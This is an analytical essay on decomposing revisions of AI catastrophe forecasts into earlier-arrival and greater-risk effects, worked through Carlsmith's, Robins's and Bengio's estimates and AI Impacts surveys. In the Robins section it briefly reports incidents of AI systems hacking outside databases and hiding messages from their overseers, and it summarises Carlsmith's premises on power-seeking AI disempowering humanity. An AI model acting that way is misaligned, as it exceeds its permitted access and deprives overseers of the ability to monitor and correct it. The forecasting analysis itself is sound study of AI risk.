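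The logarithmic split is more convenient for a forecaster who revises often. If she raises her probability of arrival one year and the risk given arrival the next, the factors are still 1.6 and 1.25, whether you look at the two revisions separately or together. Kitagawa's method gives 6 and 4 points if you apply it to each revision in turn, but 6.75 and 3.25 if you compare only the first forecast with the last. However, Kitagawa's method works with zeros, while the logarithmic split doesn't, because zero has no logarithm. De Boer says that in practice you can replace a zero with a tiny positive number, but if a forecaster once rounded her arrival probability down to 0%, the split would depend on which tiny number you chose.

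### Changes that cancel out

A figure can stay the same while both beliefs behind it change. Suppose the forecaster raises her probability of arrival by 2100 from 50% to 80%, as before, but also becomes more optimistic about safety research and lowers the risk given arrival from 20% to 12.5%. Her figure stays at 10%. Kitagawa's method gives an arrival effect of +4.9 points and a risk effect of −4.9 points.

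Someone who follows only her published figure would think she had learned nothing, though she now thinks AI is much more likely to arrive this century and a good deal safer if it does. Her priorities might well have changed too. She might care more about work that has to be ready soon, and her optimism might depend on that work continuing.

Partial cancellation is probably more common, as in South Korea's falling birth rate. Das Gupta splits the fall in the country's total fertility rate, from 6.13 births per woman in 1960 to 4.05 in 1970, among five factors. Contraception, changes in marriage and abortion together lowered the rate by 3.05. The other two factors, one of which was infertility caused by breastfeeding, raised it by 0.97. The net fall of 2.08 was therefore about a third smaller than the fall produced by the first three factors.

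Effects with opposite signs are better reported in points than as percentages of the total. If the forecaster had lowered her risk given arrival to 13% instead of 12.5%, her figure would have risen from 10% to 10.4%. The arrival effect would be 4.95 points, so saying that earlier arrival explained over 1,200% of the increase would be correct but confusing. Das Gupta gives similar advice about negative effects.

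### Earlier arrival that looks like greater risk

The two-factor split can give wrong results when the risk depends on the arrival date. Lifland's risk curve, for example, is higher for earlier arrivals. Replacing his arrival dates with the invented earlier ones raised the chance of AGI before 2060 from 62% to 90%, and the chance of a resulting catastrophe from 33.35% to 50.15%. The invented forecaster kept Lifland's risk for each arrival date, so the whole 16.8-point difference should count as an arrival effect.

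But suppose you have only the totals. Dividing 33.35% by 62% gives an average risk of 53.8%, and dividing 50.15% by 90% gives 55.7%. Kitagawa's formula gives an arrival effect of 15.3 points and a risk effect of 1.5. The risk effect is spurious, since the average risk rose only because the mix of arrival years changed.

The solution is to apply the formula separately to each arrival period. Kitagawa designed her method for this kind of problem, with age groups where a forecast has arrival periods. Oaxaca and Sierminska write it out for any number of categories, and they point out that it needs only the rates in each category and no records of individuals. For each period, you multiply the change in its share of the arrival probability by the average of its old and new risk, and you add up the results to get the arrival effect. For the risk effect, you multiply the change in each period's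 risk by the average of its old and new share. (Arrival after the end date, or never, is one more category, with no risk of catastrophe before the end date.)

| AGI arrives | Change in share | Risk, old and new | Arrival effect | Risk effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 0 | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| 2025–2030 | +22 points | 60% | +13.2 points | 0 |
| 2030–2040 | +12 points | 55% | +6.6 points | 0 |
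| 2040–2060 | −6 points | 50% | −3.0 points | 0 |
| **All arrivals before 2060** | **+28 points** | | **+16.8 points** | **0** |

Now the risk effect is zero, as it should be. Mei and Lin warn that such a split is only as informative as the inputs chosen, and that an input combining different changes can hide them. The average risk is one such input, because it changes when either the risk curve or the arrival dates change. Wide periods cause a smaller version of the same problem, since the table wouldn't show a move from 2058 to 2042.

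Even a false risk effect of 1.5 points out of 16.8 can reverse the sign of the result. If the invented forecaster also put the risk one point lower than Lifland does in every period, her figure for 2060 would be 49.25%, and her average risk would be 54.7%, still higher than his 53.8%. The two-factor split would give a risk effect of +0.7 points, making it look as if she thought AI more dangerous than he does. The split by arrival period would give −0.8 points, which at least has the right sign. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

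Lag can cause a much larger error. When the forecaster with the twenty-year lag made all her arrival dates five years earlier, her estimate of catastrophe by 2050 rose from 3.5% to 6%, but her probability of arrival by then stayed at 50%. Dividing each estimate by 50% gives 7% and 12%, so the two-factor split attributes the whole increase to greater risk given arrival, although all of it came from earlier arrival.

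The fix is to use the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 for each arrival year, which is 15% for arrival in 2035, 10% for 2040 and 5% for 2045. She added 20 points of probability to 2035 and 10 points to 2040, and took 30 points from 2045. Multiplying each change by that year's risk gives contributions of 3, 1 and −1.5 points, which add up to the full 2.5-point increase. All of the increase is an arrival effect, because the risk for each arrival year is the same before and after her revision.

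Even a split by arrival year can't always separate the two beliefs cleanly. Mei and Lin say that averaging over orders requires every mixture of old and new inputs to make sense. One such mixture combines a forecaster's new arrival dates with her old risk curve, and that may not make sense. As the commenter on Lifland's thread suggested, expecting AGI early can be a reason to assign more risk to late arrivals.

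Under the split, this would count as a risk effect because the risk curve changed. If the invented forecaster raised her risk for 2040–2060 by five points for this reason, the risk effect would be 1.1 points. You can't tell her reason from the numbers, so you would have to ask her.

### When only the total is public

Forecasters often publish a new total without a new breakdown. With a flat risk curve and no lag, earlier arrival alone can't raise the total above the old total divided by the old arrival probability, so if the new total is higher than that, the risk given arrival must have gone up.

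Suppose the forecaster who started with 50% for arrival and 10% for catastrophe now gives 30% for catastrophe but no new figure for arrival. Certainty of arrival alone would have raised her catastrophe estimate only to 20%, so her risk given arrival must have risen, to at least 30%. If she is now certain of arrival, Kitagawa's formula gives an arrival effect of 12.5 points and a risk effect of 7.5. If her arrival probability hasn't changed, the risk effect is the full 20 points. So unless she now thinks arrival is less likely, the risk effect is between 7.5 and 20 points.

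Any further information about arrival narrows the range. If she says that arrival by 2100 is at least 80% likely, the risk given arrival is between 30% and 37.5%, and the risk effect is between 7.5 and 11.4 points. But if her new total were 20% instead of 30%, and she said nothing about arrival, the risk effect could be anything from zero to the whole ten-point rise. Falls are harder to interpret, because a fall of any size could come entirely from a lower arrival probability.

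If risk depends on the arrival year, a change in expected arrival can raise the estimate at most to the highest risk for any arrival year before the end date, because the forecaster could come to expect arrival in that year. Lifland puts the risk at 60% for arrivals between 2025 and 2030, so a rise in his figure for 2060 to 58% wouldn't show that he had changed his mind about the danger. It would if his curve were flat, because earlier arrival could then raise the figure to at most 53.8%.

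The limit for a flat curve can be much too low for an early end date if there is lag. For the forecaster with the twenty-year lag, that limit is 7%, twice her current 2050 figure of 3.5%. But if she became certain that AI would arrive by 2030, all of the risk would fall before 2050, and her figure would rise almost sixfold to 20% without any change in how dangerous she thinks AI is.

### A procedure for splitting a change

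1. **Check that the two figures measure the same thing.** The end date, the definition of arrival and the kind of catastrophe should all match. In 2022, Lifland wrote that almost all of the Samotsvety forecasters seemed to give at least 5% to disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. The group's combined forecast for takeover by 2100 was 25%. Anyone who took these for an earlier and a later answer to one question would see a sharp rise, but the end dates are thirty years apart. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a table of published estimates that helps with this step. It records what each person estimated, when they did so, and whether the number is their best guess or a conditional estimate.

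2. **Find both factors at both times.** If the forecaster published only the total and the arrival probability, you can divide one by the other to get the average risk, provided that both refer to the same kind of AI and the lag is short. Someone else's arrival probability is a poor substitute, because forecasters disagree so much about arrival. (Medians from a survey need extra care, since the median forecasts for the two factors may not multiply to the median total.)

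3. **Split the change by arrival year if you can.** This requires a risk curve from before the revision and another from after it, and few forecasters have published even one. If there is a long lag, use the risk of catastrophe before the end date for each arrival year, and not the risk of catastrophe ever.

4. **If you have only the two factors, use Kitagawa's average, or the ratios if the probabilities are small.** A small positive risk effect may then be an artefact of earlier arrival, especially if the forecaster thinks early arrival is more dangerous. You can test this by trying a few plausible risk curves, such as Lifland's, and seeing whether the new arrival dates could produce the same effect on their own.

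5. **If one of the factors is missing, report a range.** Work out the split for the lowest and highest arrival probabilities that fit what the forecaster has said. If the range for the risk effect includes zero, the new figure alone can't tell you whether she thinks AI has become more dangerous.

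## Individuals who revised their figures

Few forecasters publish both an arrival probability and a risk given arrival, and even fewer do it twice. To work out how much each contributed to a change in someone's estimate, you usually need other evidence, such as the forecaster's own explanation. Carlsmith gave a full breakdown of his first estimate and only a total for his second, but he later explained why his estimate had changed.

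### Carlsmith's rise from 5% to over 10%

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of catastrophe by 2070 comes from six premises. He gave each premise a probability assuming that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the overall estimate.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
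| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until AI permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
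| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises. The end date and the kind of catastrophe hadn't changed, so the two totals are at least comparable.

If arrival means the first premise, his arrival probability was 65% and his risk given arrival was 5.1/65, or about 7.9% (7.7% using the rounded 5%). With a flat risk curve and no lag, certainty of arrival would have raised his total only to 7.9%. His new total was above 10%, so his risk given arrival must have risen. For a new total of exactly 10%, Kitagawa's formula gives a risk effect of 1.7 points if he had become certain of arrival, and 4.9 points, the whole rise, if he still gave it 65%.

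But the first premise is only that people could build these systems, and arrival means that somebody does. Somebody would also need a reason to build them, so you could count the premise about incentives as part of arrival. His arrival probability is then 52% and his risk given arrival is 9.9%. Certainty about arrival would have raised his total to that second figure, just short of 10%. His probabilities are too rough to support such a fine distinction. If he had put 41% instead of 40% on the difficulty of building safe systems, that figure would have been 10.1%.

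The delay between arrival and catastrophe weakens the limit further, because all six premises have to come true by 2070. Systems that arrive in 2040 have thirty years to disempower humanity, while systems that arrive in 2069 have one. Earlier arrival could therefore have raised his average risk given arrival even if he hadn't changed his mind about the danger. The totals are evidence, but not proof, that something other than his forecast of arrival changed.

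Carlsmith's own explanation is much better evidence. In his essay after the release of GPT-4, he says he realized fairly soon after publishing the report that 5% was too low. He had put 65% on the development of APS systems, so the 5% implied about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe if they were developed. He expected to be "more than 8% scared" when facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, let alone billions of them.

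This is a correction to his risk given arrival, and he doesn't mention expecting AI any sooner. He also says that the language models of 2022 and 2023 didn't much surprise his explicit beliefs, because he had expected rapid improvement. That suggests faster progress didn't raise his estimate, though the two totals alone don't rule it out. Some of those models came out after his note, so his remark is only indirect evidence about why he revised the estimate.

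Progress that Carlsmith expected also couldn't have justified such a large rise. A credence should have at most a 50% chance of doubling, so if you thought it more likely than not that the next model would be this good, seeing it should less than double your estimate. He gives the example of a skeptic who puts doom at one in five million and thinks it more likely than not that GPT-6 will be at least as impressive as it turns out to be. After its release, her estimate should still be below two in five million. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled, so he had either seen something he had thought unlikely or made a mistake the first time. He leaves both possibilities open but leans towards the mistake.

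### How a mistake about risk can look like a reaction to progress

Carlsmith describes how someone could make this kind of mistake. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and you put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your overall estimate should be 80% of 50% plus 20% of 10%, or 42%.

But GPT-6 is a long way off and hard to imagine, so you might skip this calculation and just say 10%, because nothing around you feels dangerous. Or you might do the calculation but guess that your estimate would be only 20% if GPT-6 were scary smart, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. Then the model is released, it is as smart as you expected, and your estimate rises to 50%.

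The release should have raised your estimate only from 18% to 20%, because you already thought there was an 80% chance of a scary smart model and had said you would be at 20% if it came. The other thirty points of the jump to 50% correct your estimate of the risk given such a model, which was too low all along. A mistake about risk can go unnoticed for years until AI improves, which makes it easy to attribute the correction to the improvement.

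The mistake could also cost you money. Carlsmith imagines that you agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, and that the ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. You think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so this seems like a good deal. When GPT-6 arrives, you think it is worth $50, but you have to sell it for $30. (He sets aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom.)

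One objection is that your later fear might be mistaken. If you are afraid of flying, you know that your estimate of the chance of a crash will go up when you board the plane, but you shouldn't raise it now. Carlsmith says that whether to trust your later estimate is a judgment call. He tends to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen much more of it, and he thinks he should also do so if his future self is less scared.

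So his estimate of the risk given arrival rose mostly because he thought harder about how he would react to advanced AI. He doesn't point to any discovery about how AI systems behave. His revision is a reason to check your own conditional probability for the same mistake, but it is weak evidence that AI was more dangerous in 2022 than it had seemed in 2021.

He also didn't need to change his mind dramatically about any one premise to double his estimate. For example, raising his probabilities for three of the six premises would bring the total to 10.0%: the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 50%, damaging power-seeking from 65% to 81%, and disempowerment from 40% to 50%.

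### Robins's rise from 3.38% to 17.42%

More recently, Liam Robins revised his estimate and published a breakdown of both the old and new figures. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, went through eleven claims that, if true, would be reasons not to expect AI doom. Fourteen months later, he went through the same claims again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

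The claims come from the podcast host Liron Shapira, who published a debate with Robins as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Robins assigned probabilities to ten of the claims (treating two as one) and combined them into what he calls his inside view, the estimate he would reach from his own reasoning alone. He then lowered it to account for other considerations, including what other people think.

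One of the claims is "AGI isn't coming soon", where Robins took AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks, and "soon" to mean by 2040. Between 2025 and 2026, he lowered the probability of this claim from 15% to 5%, which raised his arrival probability from 85% to 95%, a factor of about 1.12. His inside-view estimate rose by almost the same factor, from 37.5% to 42.2%. Dividing each estimate by its arrival probability gives a risk given arrival of 44.2% in 2025 and 44.4% in 2026.

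His estimate of doom changed little over the year because two revisions nearly cancelled out. He lowered the probability that intelligence yields moral goodness from 30% to 15%, which made doom more likely. He also became more optimistic that people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over, raising that probability from 20% to 30%.

How much each change mattered depends on how the claims fit together. His published totals match a calculation with two routes to doom. On one route, a misaligned AI tries to take over, nobody stops it, and it doesn't spare us. On the other, the AI is harmless, good or successfully aligned, but there is still a 20% chance that things go badly for humanity. In 2026 the takeover route contributes 32.9 percentage points and the other route 9.3. If the claims formed a simple chain like Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the 2026 probabilities that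 each is false would give only 6.6%.

The breakdown below first separates the effect of the change in arrival from the effect of everything that follows arrival. It then divides the remaining effect between the other two changes by calculating each one's contribution in both possible orders and averaging the results.

| Change between 2025 and 2026 | Effect on the inside view |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, from 85% to 95% | +4.43 points |
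| Intelligence yields moral goodness, from 30% to 15% | +4.31 points |
| People stop a misaligned AGI, from 20% to 30% | −4.06 points |
| **Total** | **+4.68 points** |

Robins saw the past year's incidents as reasons for both more and less concern. On morality, he cites as weak evidence AI systems that hacked into outside databases, or sent each other messages hidden from their overseers, while admitting that this was wrong. He says he has also become more doubtful that there are objective moral truths for an AI to discover. But the incidents made him more hopeful about stopping a misaligned AGI. There were serious failures short of catastrophe, and companies and governments responded to them, whereas AI safety researchers had long feared that AI might go from harmless to lethal without warning. He still thinks developers would more likely than not fail to stop a rogue superintelligence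 in time.

### Most of the rise came from deferring less

All of this accounts for less than five points in the inside view, but the published estimate rose by fourteen points. The rest comes from the adjustment Robins makes afterwards. In 2025 he multiplied his inside view by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought doom very unlikely, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed. Together, these factors divided his inside view by about eleven.

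| Date | Inside view | Adjustment | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.09 | 2.76% |
| Updated by 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.09 | 3.38% |
| Debate with Shapira, 2025 | about 38% | × 0.224 | about 8% |
| 6 August 2026 | 42.2% | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

The table also shows why the figure in Robins's first title is 2.76% but his second post starts from 3.38%. He originally gave a 50% chance that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe, mostly because he thought AI might be aligned by default. He told Shapira that a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned AI agents had answered many of the arguments he was going to make. He cut the probability of alignment by default from 40% to 15%, which lowered the chance that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe to 25% and raised his inside view to 37.5%.

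Robins's estimate then rose from about 3% to 8% during the debate, as he weakened all three multipliers and changed nothing else. Shapira had argued that the failure of past predictions is poor evidence, because nobody would be around to record a prediction that had come true. He had also pointed to a much higher estimate from Samotsvety, and to former security officials who had praised a new book about AI extinction. Robins kept his arrival probability at 85% throughout, so his estimate had tripled since the first post without any change in when he expected AI.

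In the 2026 post, Robins drops two of the multipliers. He now thinks that the failed predictions of cults and cranks are weak evidence about warnings from leading scientists in the relevant field, and he repeats that nobody survives to record an extinction. He says that some developers go ahead despite believing in the danger, and that many have since spoken up. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help slow the pace of development.

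He still gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his final figure is 60% of 0.88% plus 40% of 42.22%, or 17.42%. He says he gave them 80% the year before, which fits the old multiplier, because multiplying by 0.2 is the same as giving 80% of the weight to a forecast of zero.

Averaged over the two orders, the change in his inside view accounts for about 1.1 of the fourteen points and the change in the adjustment for about 12.9. Nearly all of the 1.1 points come from earlier arrival. Robins likewise says that new evidence raised his estimate modestly and that most of the increase came from changing his model.

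The simple two-factor method also gives an arrival effect of about 1.1 points, but it counts the other 12.9 as a risk effect. Dividing his published totals by his arrival probabilities gives a risk given arrival of 4.0% in 2025 and 18.3% in 2026. This is a fair description of his all-things-considered view, which is now that AGI is much more dangerous. But his inside view, meaning his own assessment of the danger, rose by only 0.3 points (from 44.2% to 44.4%, with the difference calculated before rounding). He mainly changed how much he defers to other people, so the inside view is the better guide to how a year of evidence about AI affected his views.

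Faster progress indirectly affected the adjustment. One reason Robins gives for trusting superforecasters less is that they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He reasons that if they were so wrong about what AI can do, they could be equally wrong about its risks. That is a fair reason for some doubt, but a forecaster could underestimate progress and still be right about what happens after arrival. Because of this indirect effect, his arrival effect of about one point leaves out some of the influence of faster progress on his estimate.

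The dates don't quite match either. His 2025 figure was for doom by 2040, but in 2026 he compares his inside view with the superforecasters' figure for 2050. Their question also covered the death of at least 10% of humanity, which is much broader than extinction. The mismatch on their side hardly affects his result because their numbers are so small. Using their 2.4% for 2100 would have raised it by less than one percentage point.

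It is harder to know how seriously to take the 3.38%. Robins told Shapira that his intuitive estimate was also 3%, and conceded that this could look like motivated reasoning, though he thought the multipliers described why he had that intuition. When the new multipliers gave 8%, his intuitive estimate was about 5%. His 95% error bars ran from roughly 0.1% to 80% or 90%, a range that includes both of his published estimates. If he arrived at the total before the breakdown, a precise split of the change describes his spreadsheet accurately but perhaps his beliefs only roughly.

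The old adjustment also has a mathematical problem. He called the multipliers Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but he applied them to the probability. Multiplying the odds by 0.09 would have turned his 37.5% into 5.1%.

Robins's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, a factor of 5.2. He should have given a rise that large at most a 19% chance beforehand. Yet in 2025 he agreed with Shapira that worry about AI seemed to be increasing, and said he would weaken his multiplier for insiders if they began to show that worry. If he thought they were fairly likely to do so, he should have raised his estimate then. He now calls the old approach completely wrong, so the largest part of the change, as in Carlsmith's case, was a correction to his earlier reasoning.

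### Estimates that fell

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum went from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years and listed eleven considerations, without weights. Three of them point to more risk and three are uncertain. These are the five that point to less:

| Reason for less risk | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| People have often predicted the end of humanity, and their reasoning has nearly always been poor | Risk given arrival |
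| AGI forecasts seem to be moving later, which gives governments more time to regulate | Arrival date, and through it the risk |
| AI revenue is spread over many companies, so governments can more easily keep control of each | Risk given arrival |
| Spread-out revenue makes enormous training runs harder to justify | Arrival date |
| The public increasingly dislikes AI and will support efforts to slow or restrict it | Both |

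Later arrival therefore seems to have contributed to the drop, but it can't explain most of it. The same post cites a combination of AGI forecasts with a median of 2030 and a 90% chance of arrival by 2045. Even if the author had once been certain of arrival by 2045, lowering that probability to 90% would reduce a 5% estimate only to 4.5%. With an end date of 2030, the arrival probability could have fallen from 100% to 50%, but that would still leave an estimate of 2.5%.

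These limits assume the risk is the same for every arrival year, but the author clearly thinks later arrival is safer. On Lifland's curve, the risk falls from 65% for the earliest arrivals to 45% for the latest. Moving from one end of the curve to the other, combined with the fall from 100% to 90%, would lower 5% to about 3.1%. So unless the author's curve was much steeper than Lifland's, a good part of the drop in the author's estimate must come from thinking AI is less dangerous.

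It is difficult to say more, because the author wrote the post in about thirty minutes, described the numbers as a matter of "vibes", and gave no end date. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why the considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. Robins also relied on the first reason in the table in 2025 but rejected it in 2026, so two people who followed the same debate moved in opposite directions on the same argument.

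Another forecaster, answering a question on the forum LessWrong, explained why their probability of doom had fallen from 85% to 70%. They described this figure as much less certain and less stable than their views about AI timelines, which they called very well thought through. Their first reason for the fall was that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had publicly said they were worried. This would presumably lower the risk given arrival, because people are more likely to prevent a disaster that respected scientists warn about. Warnings from AI developers and government officials had the opposite effect on Robins. He had lowered his estimate because he took their silence as a sign of safety, and he stopped doing so partly because they spoke up.

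The fall from 85% to 70% is also bigger than it looks because, as the questioner pointed out, the chance of avoiding doom doubled, from 15% to 30%.

### Bengio's two probabilities

In 2023, Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale.

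Bengio's figures look like a 50% chance of arrival and a risk given arrival of more than 50%, but these multiply to more than 25%, which is above his 20% total. The most likely explanation is that an attack on humanity isn't always a catastrophe. Dividing 20% by the 50% chance of arrival gives a 40% risk of catastrophe given arrival. If the chance of an attack given arrival was above 50%, his figures imply that fewer than 80% of attacks would be catastrophic. Bengio may have had other reasons for the lower total, or he may have been rounding.

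The difference affects how to interpret any later estimate he gives. If his risk given arrival was 40%, certainty of arrival within the decade could at most double his total, to 40%. If you used 50% instead, you would put the limit at 50% or more and could mistake a rise to 45% for the effect of faster progress. His figure also includes harm from people who deliberately misuse AI, which Carlsmith's excludes, so the two aren't directly comparable.

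Bengio's "within a decade" is also a rolling window. If he repeated the estimate in 2026, his arrival probability could rise just because the window would end three years later.

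## Surveys and forecasting panels whose figures moved

The easiest way to avoid confusing earlier arrival with greater danger is to ask about them separately, as AI Impacts does in its survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Respondents are asked how soon HLMI will be feasible. In another question, they are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share they give to the last outcome is their estimate of the risk if HLMI arrives, with no date by which the harm must occur.

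| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | "Extremely bad" if HLMI exists, median | Mean | Respondents giving it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The researchers' forecast for the arrival of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Their median estimate of the risk given arrival stayed at 5%, which Grace and colleagues report was also the figure in 2016. There is no sign in these figures that the researchers came to think HLMI more dangerous.

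The unchanged median is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because people mostly answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and only 38% gave at least 10%, so the median would have been 5% even if many people had changed their minds. In 2022, the median would have doubled if another 2% of respondents had raised their answers to 10%. The mean fell by about a third between the two surveys, which suggests researchers had become less worried about HLMI. But only 559 people answered this question in 2022, against 2,704 in 2023, and the later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the others, so the added venues probably don't explain the fall, but the small sample in 2022 might.

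### What a figure for 2100 would have done

Suppose the researchers had given only a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100. To estimate how that figure would have changed between surveys, you need their probability that HLMI arrives by 2100. The combined forecast in 2022 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023 those dates moved to 2027 and 2047. A Weibull curve (a standard curve for waiting times) through each pair of points gives about an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 for the 2022 survey and 90% for the 2023 survey.

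The calculation below treats the group as one forecaster with a flat risk curve. It also assumes that catastrophe requires HLMI and follows it quickly.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2050 | 40% | 54% |
| HLMI by 2100 | 80% | 90% |
| Catastrophe by 2050, using the median risk | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, using the median risk | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, using the mean risk | 11.2% | 8.1% |

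With the median risk, the figure for 2100 rises by half a point, all of it from earlier arrival, and the figure for 2050 rises by about a third. With the mean risk, the figure for 2100 falls by three points, because earlier arrival adds about 1.2 points and lower risk given arrival subtracts about 4.3. Depending on which average they used, a journalist could have reported that AI researchers had become more worried or less worried.

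The arrival probabilities for 2100 are rough because they come from extending a curve well beyond its last known point. A lognormal curve, which leaves more probability for very late arrival, gives about 70% and 80%. The figure based on the median risk still rises by half a percentage point, from 3.5% to 4%.

### The doubling in the December 2024 survey

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042. It also reports a median of 10% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023 the median was 5%.

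This 10% doesn't belong in the first table's series and doesn't show that the risk given arrival doubled, because it comes from a question that doesn't tell respondents to assume HLMI. Portfolio doesn't give a 2024 answer to the question that does.

The earlier date for HLMI probably did not cause the doubling, because the question has no end date and a five-year shift therefore has little effect on the figure. The remaining explanation seems to be a large increase in how dangerous the researchers think AI is.

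The increase is probably much smaller than it looks from the medians. In both years, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the shares answering at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41% for the three versions, and 46.5% overall. In 2024, the overall share was 51%. If the mix of versions was similar in both years, between four and five in every hundred respondents moved to 10% or higher. This raised the median from 5% to 10% because it took the overall share past one half.

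Other answers hardly changed. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 70% to 72%. The share who said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic fell from 35% to 34%, although the share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. If the researchers' estimates of the danger had really doubled, these answers would probably have changed more.

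The survey's respondents also differ from one another far more than its results change from year to year. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles for a December 2024 survey that match AI Impacts' results. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

The 2023 answers show why dividing the answers to the general question by the probability of arrival wouldn't give the missing risk given HLMI. The total risk should be no larger than the risk given arrival, unless AI can cause catastrophe without reaching HLMI. Yet only 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome when told to assume HLMI, a smaller share than for any version of the extinction question.

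Some respondents may have had weaker AI in mind. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, discussing apparent contradictions in the answers, suggests that some may not think disempowerment is extremely bad. The format could matter too, since respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in one question, while the others each concern a single outcome.

The answers to the three versions are not fully consistent either. The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more was highest, at 51%, for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it should be no more probable than the general version, where the share was 47%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The share was lowest, at 41%, for the version that adds a limit of 100 years. The same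 commenter thought the limit explained some of the difference, but considered it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

### Medians don't multiply

As with the Samotsvety averages, multiplying a group's median arrival probability by its median risk given arrival may not produce its median total risk. In the example below, three forecasters estimate both the probability of arrival and the risk given arrival. All three later raise their arrival probability but keep the same risk given arrival.

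| Forecaster | Risk given arrival | Arrival, before | Total, before | Arrival, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| Cleo | 50% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **50%** | **5%** | **80%** | **16%** |
| **Mean** | **24%** | **50%** | **5.6%** | **71.7%** | **12.6%** |

Before the revision, the median probability of arrival is 50% and the median risk given arrival is 20%. Their product is 10%, but the median total risk is 5%. The first two medians are Ben's estimates and the third is Cleo's, so the product need not equal the total.

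This can make a pure arrival effect look like a risk effect. Someone who knew only the median totals and the median arrival probabilities would calculate a risk given arrival of 10% before the revision (5% divided by 50%) and 20% after it (16% divided by 80%). The group would seem to have doubled its estimate of that risk, and Kitagawa's formula would attribute 6.5 of the eleven points to the increase, even though nobody in the group had changed their own estimate of risk given arrival.

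Multiplying the mean arrival probability by the mean risk doesn't give the mean total either. Before the revision, that product is 12% but the mean total is only 5.6%, because the people most confident of arrival give the lowest risk if it arrives. If the individual answers are available, you can split each person's change into an arrival effect and a risk effect, then average each across people. The two averages add up to the change in the mean total. The arrival effects here are 0.1, 6 and 15 points, and their mean of 7.0 equals the rise in the mean total. This procedure doesn't work for medians.

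AI Impacts required every respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes of HLMI to add up to 100%. The 2023 means in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also add up to 100%, but the medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to 75%.

A group's forecast arrival date also depends on how the survey's researchers combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

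### When the people or the questions change

A group's figure can move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five panelists put the risk given arrival at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, so the median is 5%. If the two least worried panelists leave and their replacements say 20% and 30%, the median becomes 20%.

Each AI Impacts survey takes a new sample of the profession, so most respondents probably differ from one survey to the next. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. If the researchers who expect HLMI soonest increasingly work at these companies, the survey could understate how much the profession's expectations have changed.

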